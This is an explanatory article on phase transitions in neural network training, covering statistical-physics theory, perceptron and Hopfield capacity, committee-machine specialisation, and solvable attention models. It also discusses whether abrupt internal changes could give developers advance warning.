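# Phase transitions in neural networks' internal representations during training, and what they mean for AI safety

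## What a phase transition is and what it would mean inside a neural network

A phase transition is an abrupt change in how a system of many interacting parts is organised, which happens while an outside condition varies smoothly. Water turns to ice as its temperature drops below 0°C, and a magnet loses its magnetism when heated above a certain temperature. Since the 1980s, physicists have applied the mathematics of phase transitions to artificial neural networks, and they have found simple networks that switch abruptly from one solution of a task to another as the number of training examples increases. Researchers who study modern language models also use the term for sudden changes during training, both in what a model can do and in how it encodes its input. They often use it loosely, and it is hard to judge whether it fits without knowing the strict meaning. Such changes matter for AI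 safety because a developer who tests a model only occasionally may miss one that happens between tests.

### Training, and what there is to see inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. At each training step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and researchers have learned most of what they know about how networks change in training by comparing them. A language model usually begins with pretraining, in which it learns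 to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, computing long lists of numbers called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the network's internal representation of it. Researchers can record activations for thousands of inputs and check, for example, whether they vary in many independent ways or only a few. They can also look for feature directions. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and movement along one direction in that space may correspond to a recognisable property of the input, such as whether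 the text is in French. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, researchers can also examine attention patterns. At each position in the text, a component called an attention head assigns attention weights to the positions and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Researchers can plot the weights to see whether a head spreads them evenly or puts nearly all the weight on the previous token.

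Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied how representations reorganise in a tiny network that represents six features in two dimensions. The network represents features as arrows in a plane, and the arrows' tips tend to form regular polygons. In a pentagon, five features have arrows and the sixth has none, while in a hexagon all six have arrows and the loss is lower. During training, the loss often plateaus and then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange.

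### Control parameters, order parameters and the free energy

To call such a rearrangement a phase transition in the physicist's sense, one has to name a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as the temperature of a magnet. The order parameter is a number that summarises the state of the whole system and changes qualitatively at the transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) gives as examples the density of a fluid, the magnetisation of a magnet and the size of a connected cluster. For a magnet made of N atomic spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), the order parameter m is the average spin.

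Networks have such quantities too. *Phase transitions of neural networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes a "student" network that learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" network of the same design. The control parameter is the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, which reaches 1 when the student matches the teacher exactly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses two numbers for an attention head: how much of the attention pattern is spread evenly over the text, and how much focuses on the preceding token.

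It may seem surprising that one or two numbers can stand in for millions of weights. The reason, which Tong (2017), in *Statistical Field Theory*, works out for the magnet, is a matter of counting. A great many microscopic arrangements share the same m. Each arrangement has a probability that falls exponentially with its energy. Add up the probabilities of all the arrangements with a given m and the total has the form

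p(m) ∝ e^(−N f(m)),

where f(m) is the free energy per spin (with the temperature absorbed into it). A value of m has a low free energy if its arrangements have low energy, or if there are very many of them. Since N multiplies f in the exponent, a small difference in f becomes a huge difference in probability once N is large, and the system sits at the lowest point of the curve f(m). In Kinzel's student network the training error takes the place of the energy, and the settings of the weights take the place of the arrangements of spins. With few examples the sheer number of mediocre weight settings wins. With many examples their errors cost too much, and the rare good setting takes over.

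The Soviet physicist Lev Landau wrote f near a transition as a short polynomial in m whose coefficients depend on the control parameter. Three such polynomials are enough for most of the literature on networks. In each, r is the control parameter and falls as the experiment proceeds.

**Second-order transition.** Take

f(m) = ½ r m² + ¼ m⁴.

While r is positive, the curve has a single valley with its bottom at m = 0. When r turns negative, that point becomes a hump between two new valleys, whose bottoms are at m = ±√(−r). The order parameter m changes continuously but with a kink at r = 0. Its magnitude is 0 up to the transition, then 0.1 at r = −0.01 and 0.2 at r = −0.04. As r approaches 0, the valley floor flattens, so m is held in place less strongly and fluctuates more widely. In principle, we could use these growing fluctuations to detect that a transition is near.

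**First-order transition.** Now take

f(m) = ½ r m² − m⁴ + ½ m⁶.

At r = 1 this equals ½ m² (1 − m²)², which is zero at m = 0 and m = ±1, with a barrier in between. The two competing solutions are therefore equally deep. The valley at zero is deeper when r is slightly above 1, and the outer valleys are deeper when r is slightly below 1, so the lowest point jumps from 0 to about ±1 as r falls past 1. But the valley at zero survives until r reaches 0. A system that starts there can stay there long after a better solution exists, as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. That valley also does not flatten as r approaches 1, so the fluctuations that precede a second-order transition need not appear. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a capability that arrives by a first-order transition may give no advance signal, though their argument concerns the order parameter of one simplified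 attention head.

**Crossover.** Return to the second-order polynomial and add a small constant push:

f(m) = −0.001 m + ½ r m² + ¼ m⁴.

The push favours positive m from the start, so m is never exactly zero. It still climbs quickly, from about 0.01 at r = 0.1 to about 0.32 at r = −0.1. On a plot with a wide horizontal axis this looks like a sudden jump, but zooming in shows a smooth curve, however large the system is. A fast change like this, with no singularity, is called a crossover.

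### Why real systems only approximate a transition

The kinks and jumps above belong to the lowest point of f, and the system sits exactly there only when N is infinite. Kadanoff gives the general argument. All the thermal properties of a system follow from a sum of exponentials, one for each possible arrangement. If the number of arrangements is finite, the sum is smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth and no quantity derived from it can jump. At a meeting in 1937, physicists still could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

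Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, points out that a bucket of water has some 10²⁵ molecules, so the change when it freezes is too steep for anyone to tell from a true discontinuity. The infinite system is useful for finding where large finite systems change sharply. In the infinite limit, Hohm defines a transition as first-order if the slope of the equilibrium free energy is discontinuous at some value of the control parameter, and as second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change is not.

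For the first-order polynomial, the rounding disappears quickly as N grows. At r = 0.98 the outer valleys are deeper than the central one by about 0.01. With N = 100, the odds favouring the outer solution are e¹, or less than 3 to 1, so repeated experiments would find the system sometimes in each state, and their average would rise gradually from 0 towards 1 as r fell. With N = 1,000, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

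So no actual network has a phase transition in the strict sense, and we can't tell from one network's steep curve whether it is a rounded transition or a crossover. The two differ in how the curve changes as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference in a small transformer that learns addition on a clock face with p hours. The size variable is p, the control parameter is the fraction of all possible sums in the training set, and the order parameter compares how much the internal activations vary along their five strongest directions with how much they vary along all the others. If there is a transition, the change should get steeper as p grows, suitably normalised curves for different p should cross at a common point, and the peak in the scatter between repeated runs should keep rising. In a crossover, that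 peak levels off. Bi and colleagues found the pattern of a transition but could not tell whether it was first- or second-order. They compared it with only one simple formula for levelling off and tested p only up to 397, so a slower crossover remains possible.

Choosing p as the measure of size also takes a lot of judgement, because a network, unlike a magnet, has no single obvious size. The candidates include its width, depth, number of weights, input length and task complexity. Bi and colleagues rejected the first three because varying them changes the model as well as the scale of the problem.

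### Three uses of the term in machine learning

Papers on neural networks speak of phase transitions along at least three different axes.

When the curve is plotted against the amount of data, each point is a separate network, trained to completion on a given number of examples. This use of "phase transition" is the closest to physics, and it has exact mathematics behind it. The Bayesian version assigns every possible setting of the weights a probability, based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Chen and colleagues show that as examples accumulate, most of this probability can jump from one region of weight space to another, for instance from the pentagons of their toy network to the hexagons.

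When the axis is training time, one follows a single network from step to step. This is the axis that matters to anyone monitoring a training run, and it is also where the theory is least secure. A magnet at a given temperature has time to settle before anyone measures it, whereas a network at step 10,000 is still changing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) relays a warning from an earlier review by Bahri and colleagues that deep learning runs far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there. Chen and colleagues call these changes dynamical transitions and concede that their formal status is unclear. They conjecture that each one reflects an underlying Bayesian transition in the amount of data. Their toy network fits the conjecture but does not prove it, and a network may also improve in sudden steps solely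 because of the path the training algorithm takes.

Some studies look for transitions by comparing fully trained models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues (2022), whose work did much to spread the term, plotted the accuracy of several families of language models against the logarithm of their size and found step-like curves on tasks such as arithmetic. In physics, researchers vary a quantity such as temperature to produce a transition, and increase the system's size to test whether the transition is real. In these studies, model size plays the role of temperature. Researchers dispute whether the steps reflect the models or the way the tasks are scored.

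A sudden change as one quantity increases, such as the amount of data, does not imply a sudden change over another, such as training time. A task might become learnable only above a sharp threshold of data, and a network with plenty of data might still learn it gradually. Similarly, a large model may have a skill that a smaller one lacks without having acquired it suddenly during training.

Much of the literature uses the term more loosely, for any fast qualitative change. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply it to shifts in behaviour or in representations "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously". This is reasonable for a survey, as long as nobody then uses the physics to draw conclusions about, say, warning signs. Hong and Hong claim a transition in the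 stricter sense, but their evidence is thin. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found that several statistics of the text it generated, including word length and the number of correctly formed words, shifted together early in training. This is good evidence of a fast change in output. But they tested only one size of network, so they cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover, and none of their statistics measures anything inside the network.

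The looser usage also combines three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether the internal change is sudden. Barez and colleagues note that a capability can appear abruptly while the mechanism beneath it grows gradually, so a jump in test scores is weak evidence of a sudden internal change. The second is whether anyone can detect the internal change during training. This is hard because researchers have mostly worked out what to measure by analysing the finished model and then going back through its checkpoints. The third is whether the internal change coincides with a sudden change in behaviour. If the internal change comes first, a developer who measures it gets some advance warning. If the two happen together, measuring the internal change gives no earlier warning than a well-chosen behavioural test at the same checkpoint.

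## Capacity and learning transitions in simple networks

Physicists can calculate transitions exactly only in networks far simpler than a language model. The control parameter in these calculations is nearly always the amount of data. The oldest results are about memory. The results most relevant to internal representations are about hidden units, the units between input and output. These all do the same job when data are scarce and different jobs when data are plentiful.

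### How much a perceptron can memorise

The perceptron is the simplest neural network. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Geometrically, an input is a point in N-dimensional space, the weights define a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the origin, and the output depends on which side of the boundary the point is on.

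P points can be labeled +1 or −1 in 2^P ways. In 1965, Thomas Cover published for engineers the number of these labelings that some choice of weights can produce, though the mathematics is older. Cover and Efron trace it to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

Call the number C(P, N), and add one more point. Take any labelling of the old points that some boundary achieves. If the boundary can swing until it passes through the new point, without crossing an old one on the way, then a nudge in either direction gives the new point either label, and the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. A boundary that has to pass through the new point has one dimension fewer to move in, so C(P, N−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence

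C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

This is the addition rule behind Pascal's triangle. Starting from C(1, N) = 2, it gives

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)],

provided that every set of N points is linearly independent, as random points almost always are.

For a perceptron with N weights and P patterns, the fraction of the 2^P possible labellings that it can learn equals the probability that P−1 fair coin tosses give at most N−1 heads. By symmetry, this is exactly half when P = 2N. With 5 weights and 10 patterns, for example, it is the probability of at most 4 heads in 9 tosses, so the perceptron can learn 512 of the 1,024 labellings. With 15 patterns, it can learn 2,942 of 32,768, or about 9 per cent.

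The fall in the fraction of labellings a perceptron can learn gets sharper as the network grows. For a large perceptron with N weights and P patterns, the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for this fraction that simplifies to ½[1 + erf((2N − P)/√(2P))], where erf is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The midpoint of the fall grows as N, but its width grows only as √N. At 10 per cent past the midpoint, a perceptron with 5 weights can still learn 38 per cent of labellings, but one with 500 weights can learn only about 0.1 per cent. Below the midpoint, Kinzel calculates that for 250 random points in 200 dimensions, the chance that a perceptron cannot learn a random labelling is about 4 in 10²³. In an infinite perceptron, the fraction drops from 1 to 0 at exactly two patterns per weight.

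In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the volume V of all weight settings that store every pattern, as a fraction of all settings of a given length. This shows how much room there is around a solution, whereas counting shows only whether one exists. Each new pattern reduces V. A few sets of patterns with a very large V dominate its average and make it misleading, so she averaged log V instead, using the replica method that physicists had developed for disordered magnets. This method involves calculating the average of Vⁿ, which describes n copies of the network given the same patterns, and then extrapolating to n = 0. The order parameter is the overlap between two solutions picked at random. It rises towards 1 as patterns are added, and at capacity the remaining solutions have shrunk to a point.

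Gardner's method also covers a stricter demand, that each pattern should lie at least a distance κ, called the margin, on the correct side of the boundary. If we scale the distances so that they have a standard deviation of 1 for random weights, the capacity in patterns per weight is

α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² e^(−t²/2) dt/√(2π), with t running from −κ to infinity.

The integral is the mean squared amount by which random patterns fall short of the margin. With no margin it equals ½, which gives a capacity of 2, Cover's limit. A margin of 0.5 cuts the capacity to 0.96, and a margin of 1 cuts it to 0.52. Researchers now use manifold capacity, which builds on this calculation, to measure the representations of trained networks.

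### Memory that fails all at once

John Hopfield's 1982 model stores patterns in a network of N neurons, each either +1 or −1, with every neuron connected to every other. The strength of the connection between two neurons is proportional to the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they disagree. To recall a pattern, one starts the network in a noisy version of it and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its weighted input. In Kinzel's example, a network of 400 neurons stores 32 patterns, including a picture of the letter A, and restores that picture from a noisy version in a few steps.

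The order parameter here is the overlap between the final state and the stored pattern. It stays close to 1 up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons, and then collapses because errors compound. Each neuron receives a signal from the pattern being recalled and interference from all the others. If a few neurons are wrong, the signal weakens and the interference grows, which makes more neurons wrong. Just below the limit, this process stops with about 1.6 per cent of neurons in error, but just above it the errors keep spreading until the network settles into a state essentially unrelated to what it stored.

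The limit comes from Hopfield's rule for setting the connections. Other connections could hold up to two patterns per neuron, by Cover's count. But those connections are not symmetric between pairs of neurons, so the equilibrium theory does not apply to them.

### The jump to perfect generalisation

A network that memorises random labels has no rule to find, so physicists study learning by training a student network on labels from a teacher network. If both are perceptrons, the fraction of new inputs on which they disagree is arccos(R)/π, where R is the overlap between their weights. If the weights can take any real value, this fraction shrinks smoothly as the number of training examples grows.

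Géza Györgyi found in 1990 that this changes completely if every weight must be either +1 or −1. At about 1.24 examples per weight, the best student jumps from a mediocre match to an exact copy of the teacher. Kinzel presents a version with very noisy training, which Seung and colleagues worked out in 1992 and which is simple enough to check by hand. The free energy per weight is

f(R) = (a/π) arccos R − s(R),

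s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

Here a is the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level (the temperature). The first term is the penalty for the student's errors. The second, the entropy, measures how many weight settings have overlap R with the teacher. Exactly one setting has R = 1, and it makes no errors, so both terms are zero there and f = 0. When a is small, students that only partly match the teacher have a lower f, because there are so many of them. Their lowest f rises to 0 at a = 1.69, where the student with that f has an overlap of about 0.58 and gets about 30 per cent of new inputs wrong. Above a = 1.69, the exact copy of the teacher has the lowest f.

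The student can't improve gradually from mediocre to perfect because near-perfect students have higher free energy than either, which creates a barrier. Flipping 1 per cent of the teacher's weights produces a student that gets 6.4 per cent of inputs wrong. At a = 1.69, those errors add 0.108 to the free energy, while the freedom to choose which weights to flip subtracts only 0.056. The local minimum of free energy for mediocre students persists until a = 2.08.

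A network can also fit all its training data without learning the underlying rule. In the parity machine, several hidden units each output +1 or −1, and the network multiplies their outputs. Kinzel reports that a parity machine can fit a number of training examples proportional to its number of input units and still do no better than chance on new examples. Past a critical number of training examples, its error on new ones falls suddenly.

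### Hidden units that take on different roles

None of this involves a rearrangement of parts inside the network, which requires hidden units. The standard model with hidden units is the committee machine, in which each of K hidden units receives the whole input and the network adds up their outputs or takes a majority vote.

Kinzel's review describes a committee of three voting units with binary weights that learns from a single perceptron, the teacher. With few examples, all three units have the same partial overlap with the teacher. At a critical number of examples, one unit matches the teacher exactly and the error drops. With more examples, a second unit does the same and the error drops to zero. Two votes out of three are a majority, so the third unit's weights no longer matter, and it ends up with no overlap with the teacher.

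When the teacher is also a committee, each student unit can specialise by pairing with a different teacher unit, but the task doesn't determine which pairs with which. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so every solution has equivalents under all K! orderings of its units. Physicists call this permutation symmetry, and specialisation breaks it. Attention heads in the same layer are interchangeable in the same way.

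In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr calculated this for units with a smooth S-shaped response. Their order parameters are overlaps between weight vectors. R is the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit, S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units, and C is the overlap between two student units. The difference Δ = R − S measures specialisation. At Δ = 0, every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally, so each has learned the same average of the teacher units. The student is a perfect copy of the teacher when R = 1 and S = C = 0.

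With two hidden units, the transition is second-order. The control parameter is the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level, and Δ stays at zero until this ratio reaches 23.7. Beyond that threshold, Δ grows as the square root of the distance from it, as a magnet's order parameter does. The error curve has a kink at the threshold. With three or more units, the transition is first-order and has three thresholds.

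| Hidden units K | Specialised solution appears | Specialised solution becomes best | Unspecialised solution stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | about 12.6 × K |

Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference to an extra symmetry in the two-unit case. With only two teacher units, exchanging R and S only relabels the teacher units, so Δ and −Δ are equivalent and the free energy can contain only even powers of Δ. With three units, a negative Δ means that each student unit resembles every teacher unit *except* its own, which is a different arrangement with a different error. Cubic terms can then appear, and one is enough to produce a jump. For example, ½rΔ² − Δ³ + ½Δ⁴ equals ½Δ²(1 − Δ)² at r = 1, with equally deep minima at Δ = 0 and Δ = 1 and a barrier between them.

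The last column of the table matters most for training. With 100 hidden units, the specialised solution becomes best at about 69, but training can still get stuck in the unspecialised one until about 1,257, which takes about 18 times as many examples.

The calculation is exact only for very noisy training. Biehl and colleagues also simulated networks with 50 inputs at a moderate noise level and recorded the overlaps between student and teacher units. In networks with either two or four hidden units, the overlaps formed a single cluster below the transition and two separate clusters above it.

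Specialisation can have a surprisingly small effect on the error. In the limit of many hidden units, a student with no overlap at all has an error of 1/3, and the blurred-average student reduces this to about 0.015. So about 95 per cent of the error disappears before any unit specialises. This happens because the S-shaped units are close to linear over much of their range, and a sum of nearly linear units depends mostly on the sum of their weights, which the average captures. In this model, someone who watched only the error on a coarse scale could easily miss the largest reorganisation of the hidden units.

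A training setting can also determine whether there is a jump. Biehl and colleagues fixed the length of each student weight vector to match the teacher's, information that would be unavailable in practice. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, a follow-up by Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, let the lengths vary. The weights then grew without limit unless training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a small penalty, even a network with a single unit jumped between a solution with a very long weight vector and a more accurate one with a short vector. The jump disappeared when the penalty was six times as large.

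### When the data suffice but the algorithm fails

All these thresholds describe the best available solution, but an algorithm still has to find it. In a first-order transition, it can get stuck in the local minimum around the old solution. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between the best available solution and what an algorithm finds.

They studied committees whose hidden units output only +1 or −1, with a teacher of the same design and random inputs. They first proved, under one technical assumption, the formula for the lowest error any student can reach, which physicists had obtained by the replica method. They then adapted an efficient algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), to this problem. AMP keeps an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty, and repeatedly updates both from the data. For very large networks, its progress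 follows a simple recursion for the overlaps, and the points where the recursion settles are the stationary points of the free energy. The theory therefore predicts both the lowest achievable error and the error AMP reaches.

With two hidden units and real-valued weights, specialisation sets in continuously at 2.04 examples per input dimension, and approximate message passing (AMP) finds the specialised solution from that point. With binary weights, perfect generalisation is possible from 1.54 examples per input dimension, but AMP reaches it only from 1.99.

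With many hidden units, the gap grows very large. A specialised solution appears at 7.17 examples per input per hidden unit and becomes the best one at 7.65. The lowest possible error then drops from a plateau of about 0.28 and eventually falls as 1.25 divided by that ratio, so at a ratio of 25 it would be about 0.05. AMP's error stays at about 0.28. Aubin and colleagues concluded that AMP needs the number of examples per input to grow as K² to reach the lowest possible error, although growth as K would be enough in principle. Biehl and colleagues had found the same K² scaling for the point at which their unspecialised solution becomes unstable.

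The region in between is the "hard" phase, also called a statistical-to-computational gap. The examples contain enough information to determine the teacher, and an exhaustive search would find it in time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The view that nothing faster would work rests on an unproven conjecture that AMP is the best efficient algorithm for problems of this kind. Aubin and colleagues noted that discovering a hard phase in other problems had led people to design better algorithms, and they expected the same here.

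### Wide and deep networks

Committee machines have far fewer hidden units than inputs, but the layers of modern networks are about as wide as their inputs, and for decades no exact method covered layers that wide. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues analyse networks with one or more such layers, trained on about as many examples as they have weights, in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025; published in *Physical Review X* in 2026). The teacher again has the same design as the student.

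They find two phases, separated by a critical amount of data. With less data, the student fits a simplified version of the teacher, containing at most its linear and quadratic parts, without matching any individual hidden unit. They call this phase universal because the error does not depend on how the teacher's hidden weights are distributed. With more data, individual student units begin to align with individual teacher units, the same specialisation seen in the committee machine.

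The order in which units specialise depends on the readout weights, which set how strongly each hidden unit affects the output. If the weights are all equal, the units specialise together in one transition. If the weights take two magnitudes, the units with larger weights specialise first, and the others follow in a second transition that has only a small effect on the error. If the weights vary continuously, there is an endless sequence of tiny transitions, and the overall change is much smoother. This last case is probably the most relevant to language models, whose features presumably differ greatly in importance. If so, the single sharp transition in the classical models may be an artefact of giving every unit the same weight.

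In networks with two hidden layers and continuously varying readout weights, the layer nearest the input specialises first. When the readout weights are equal, the second layer specialises after the first, in a sharp jump. Learning a deeper teacher network also takes more data per layer.

Barbier and colleagues then ran training algorithms from random starting weights, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weight settings in proportion to their probability, and Adam, a standard optimiser in deep learning. With readout weights that were all equal or took only a few values, both quickly reached the error of the universal phase, or twice that error in one case, and then stopped improving. The time to escape this plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Giving the student five times as many hidden units as the teacher helped Adam get closer to the universal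 error, but it still did not reach the specialised solution. With two hidden layers, Monte Carlo got stuck after only the first layer had specialised, and Adam did not get that far.

The hard region found in 2018 also appears in much more realistic networks, at least when the teacher's units have only a few distinct strengths. When the strengths vary continuously, Barbier and colleagues saw no clear sign of hardness, but they call their tests inconclusive. The smoother transition may also be easier to get through, but larger experiments are needed to test this.

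### What the calculations take for granted

The exact results assume infinitely large networks. This is the mildest of the assumptions, since simulations with 10,000 inputs agree closely with Aubin and colleagues' curves, and Barbier and colleagues get good agreement with only 150 to 200. At finite size, the transitions are less sharp. Kinzel gives the example of a method that looks for the direction separating two overlapping clouds of data. In theory, it finds nothing until the number of data points passes a critical value, but in a simulation with 1,000 inputs the kink at that value becomes a smooth bend.

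They also assume random inputs with no structure. Barbier and colleagues relaxed this assumption by using shrunken images of handwritten digits as inputs, and the theory still predicted the error well except when data were scarce. But a random teacher network still supplied the labels. In real tasks the labels have structure too, and there is no teacher whose units can be compared with the student's. A developer therefore couldn't measure overlap with a teacher in a language model.

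The theory assumes that the student has settled, either into the best solution or into a valley it can't easily leave. This is its most serious assumption for anyone watching a training run. Barbier and colleagues state that they make no theoretical claims about how learning unfolds. According to *how ai learns*, an article from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Barbier works, the team plans to study whether the algorithms used in practice can reach the ideal performance.

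## Transitions in solvable models of attention

Attention layers are harder to analyze mathematically than the networks described so far, because the way they combine their inputs depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Physicists have found solvable versions only in the last few years, and these have one layer and perform very simple tasks.

In dot-product attention, each token enters the layer as a vector, and an attention head multiplies it by two weight matrices to get a query and a key. The score between two positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other. For each position, a function called softmax turns its scores s₁, …, s_L with all L positions into attention weights

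w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_L)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The head then outputs the average of the token vectors, weighted by w (usually after multiplying them by a third matrix). Nothing in this recipe depends on word order, so designers usually add a positional encoding to each token, a vector that marks its place. A score can therefore depend on what the tokens are, on where they are, or on both.

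### Attention by position and attention by meaning

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, calculated when a head relies on position and when it relies on content. As in the committee machine, a student learns from a teacher, but here both are attention layers. Each sentence has two tokens, which are vectors of d random numbers. The teacher's attention weights are a mixture:

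(1 − ω) × (weights computed from the tokens' content) + ω × (a fixed table of weights).

In the main example, the fixed table makes each position put 60 per cent of its attention on itself and 40 per cent on the other position, whatever the tokens are. The student has one head, which uses the same vector of d weights for queries and keys. The two order parameters are the overlap θ between the student's and teacher's weight vectors and the overlap m between the student's weight vector and the positional encoding. The control parameter is the number of training sentences divided by d.

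The training loss has two important minima. At the positional minimum, m is above zero and θ is zero, so the head's scores depend on position but not on the content the teacher uses. At the semantic minimum, θ is above zero and m is zero. The positional minimum is the lower of the two until the amount of data passes a critical value, above which the semantic minimum is lower. Both order parameters jump at this value, so the transition is first-order in the sense defined earlier. The critical value rises with ω, because a larger ω weakens the content-based part of the teacher.

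The student's error on new sentences drops noticeably at the transition. Cui and colleagues also trained a simpler layer that can learn only a fixed table of weights. In their main example, this layer outperformed the attention head throughout the positional phase. In every setting they tried, the head overtook it only at or beyond the critical amount of data.

But two internal solutions can perform equally well. In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often each letter occurs in a sequence of 15. They found one solution whose attention pattern hardly depends on the letters and another in which identical letters attend to each other. Both were close to 100 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone could not show which one the transformer had learned.

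The numerical check of the main result is seriously limited by its choice of starting point. With d = 1,000, gradient descent ended up where the theory predicted, but only because Cui and colleagues started it at the positional encoding or at the teacher's weights, which are unknown in practice. When they started from random weights with d = 100, Adam sometimes reached the positional minimum and sometimes the semantic one. For larger d, it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and in many runs it found neither. The theory also assumes, without proof, that a message-passing algorithm similar to AMP converges.

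The transition also depends on how the teacher combines position and content. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) describes a variant in which the teacher adds positional information before the softmax instead of after it. As ω increases in this variant, the best solution moves smoothly from semantic to positional, without a phase transition.

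### How a previous-token head appears

Lavie and colleagues analysed a task in which the network has to output the preceding token at every position in a sequence. Each training sequence has 25 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of five. A head that does this task is called a previous-token head, and it is one of the two parts of an induction head, which language models use to continue repeated text. Because the tokens are independent, a head that attends evenly to the whole sequence can learn only how common each token is in it.

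Suppose that each position puts a share s of its attention on the preceding token and spreads the rest evenly over all L positions. Softmax weights add up to 1, so s describes the whole pattern. To reach a share s, the preceding token's score has to exceed the other scores by

ln[(1 + (L − 1)s) / (1 − s)].

Large scores need large weights, which the theory penalises in proportion to the square of the gap between scores. Relative to the share, the penalty grows quickly at first and then more slowly. With 25 positions, doubling the share from 1 to 2 per cent more than triples the penalty, but doubling it from 10 to 20 per cent only slightly more than doubles the penalty. The improvement in fit counteracts the penalty, accelerating at first and later levelling off.

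This produces two minima. At very small shares the penalty soon grows faster than the fit improves, which leaves a minimum close to even attention. At middling shares the penalty rises less steeply, and the fit improves faster than the penalty grows. At large shares the fit can improve little further, so a second minimum forms where the head clearly favours the preceding token. More training examples increase the value of a good fit and deepen the second minimum. At about 300 examples it becomes the deeper of the two, and the best value of s jumps. This is a first-order transition, and the loss drops abruptly.

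Lavie and colleagues then replaced softmax with linear attention, which uses the scores, divided by the sequence length, as weights. These weights need not add up to 1, so the theory needs separate numbers for even attention and for attention to the preceding token, and both can be zero. Reversing the sign of both numbers does not change the free energy, so only even powers can appear in it, and the first change is a second-order transition in which even attention grows continuously from zero. The formula gives 23 examples for this transition, although Lavie and colleagues place it at about 100 in describing their training runs.

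Under linear attention, copying appears later, at around 320 examples, and as a crossover. Evenly spread attention includes some attention to the preceding token. Once this attention is above zero, it acts on the copying part like the small constant push in the crossover polynomial, so copying never starts from exactly zero. Replacing one function in the layer therefore turns a jump into a gradual change on the same task.

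To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks with Adam at each of 14 dataset sizes between 1 and 800. Every softmax network reached the solution that the theory predicts, even though first-order transitions in the committee machine trap algorithms in the old solution. This may be because training moves through the space of all the weights, where there may be a way around a barrier along s. Some linear-attention networks did get trapped, so their results fell into two groups, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the group with the lower loss. Selecting runs by loss rather than by agreement with the theory is fair for testing a claim about the best solution, but the smooth curves for linear attention describe only the successful runs.

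They also used a noisy training method that, given enough time, serves the same purpose as Monte Carlo sampling. Its results also agreed with the theory, except for some large fluctuations near the crossover. They started it from the weights Adam had found, so this test provides little evidence about whether training can find the solution from scratch.

The derivation assumes a very wide network (the experiments used 10,000 dimensions for 25 tokens) and strong noise. It covers a single head that learns from labelled examples of copying, whereas induction heads in language models form during next-token prediction.

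### Heads that take on different roles

Both of these models have a single head, so they cannot show heads dividing up a task. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study a layer with several heads. Each input is a sequence of tokens, each a vector of D random numbers, and one token at a random position also contains a signal built from a few hidden feature directions. The network has to return that token. Each head scores a token by taking its dot product with the head's own weight vector, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. The order parameters are the overlaps of the heads with the features and with each other. The control parameter is the number of training sequences divided by D.

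The simplest version has two heads and two features. One feature always has the same sign, and the other has a random sign in each sequence. Two identical heads can use the constant feature but not the flipping one. To use both, one head has to respond to the positive sign and the other to the negative. The two heads are identical below a critical amount of data. Above it, one head's overlap with the flipping feature increases continuously and the other's decreases. The error curve has a kink at the critical amount. This is a second-order transition, like the one in a committee machine with two hidden units.

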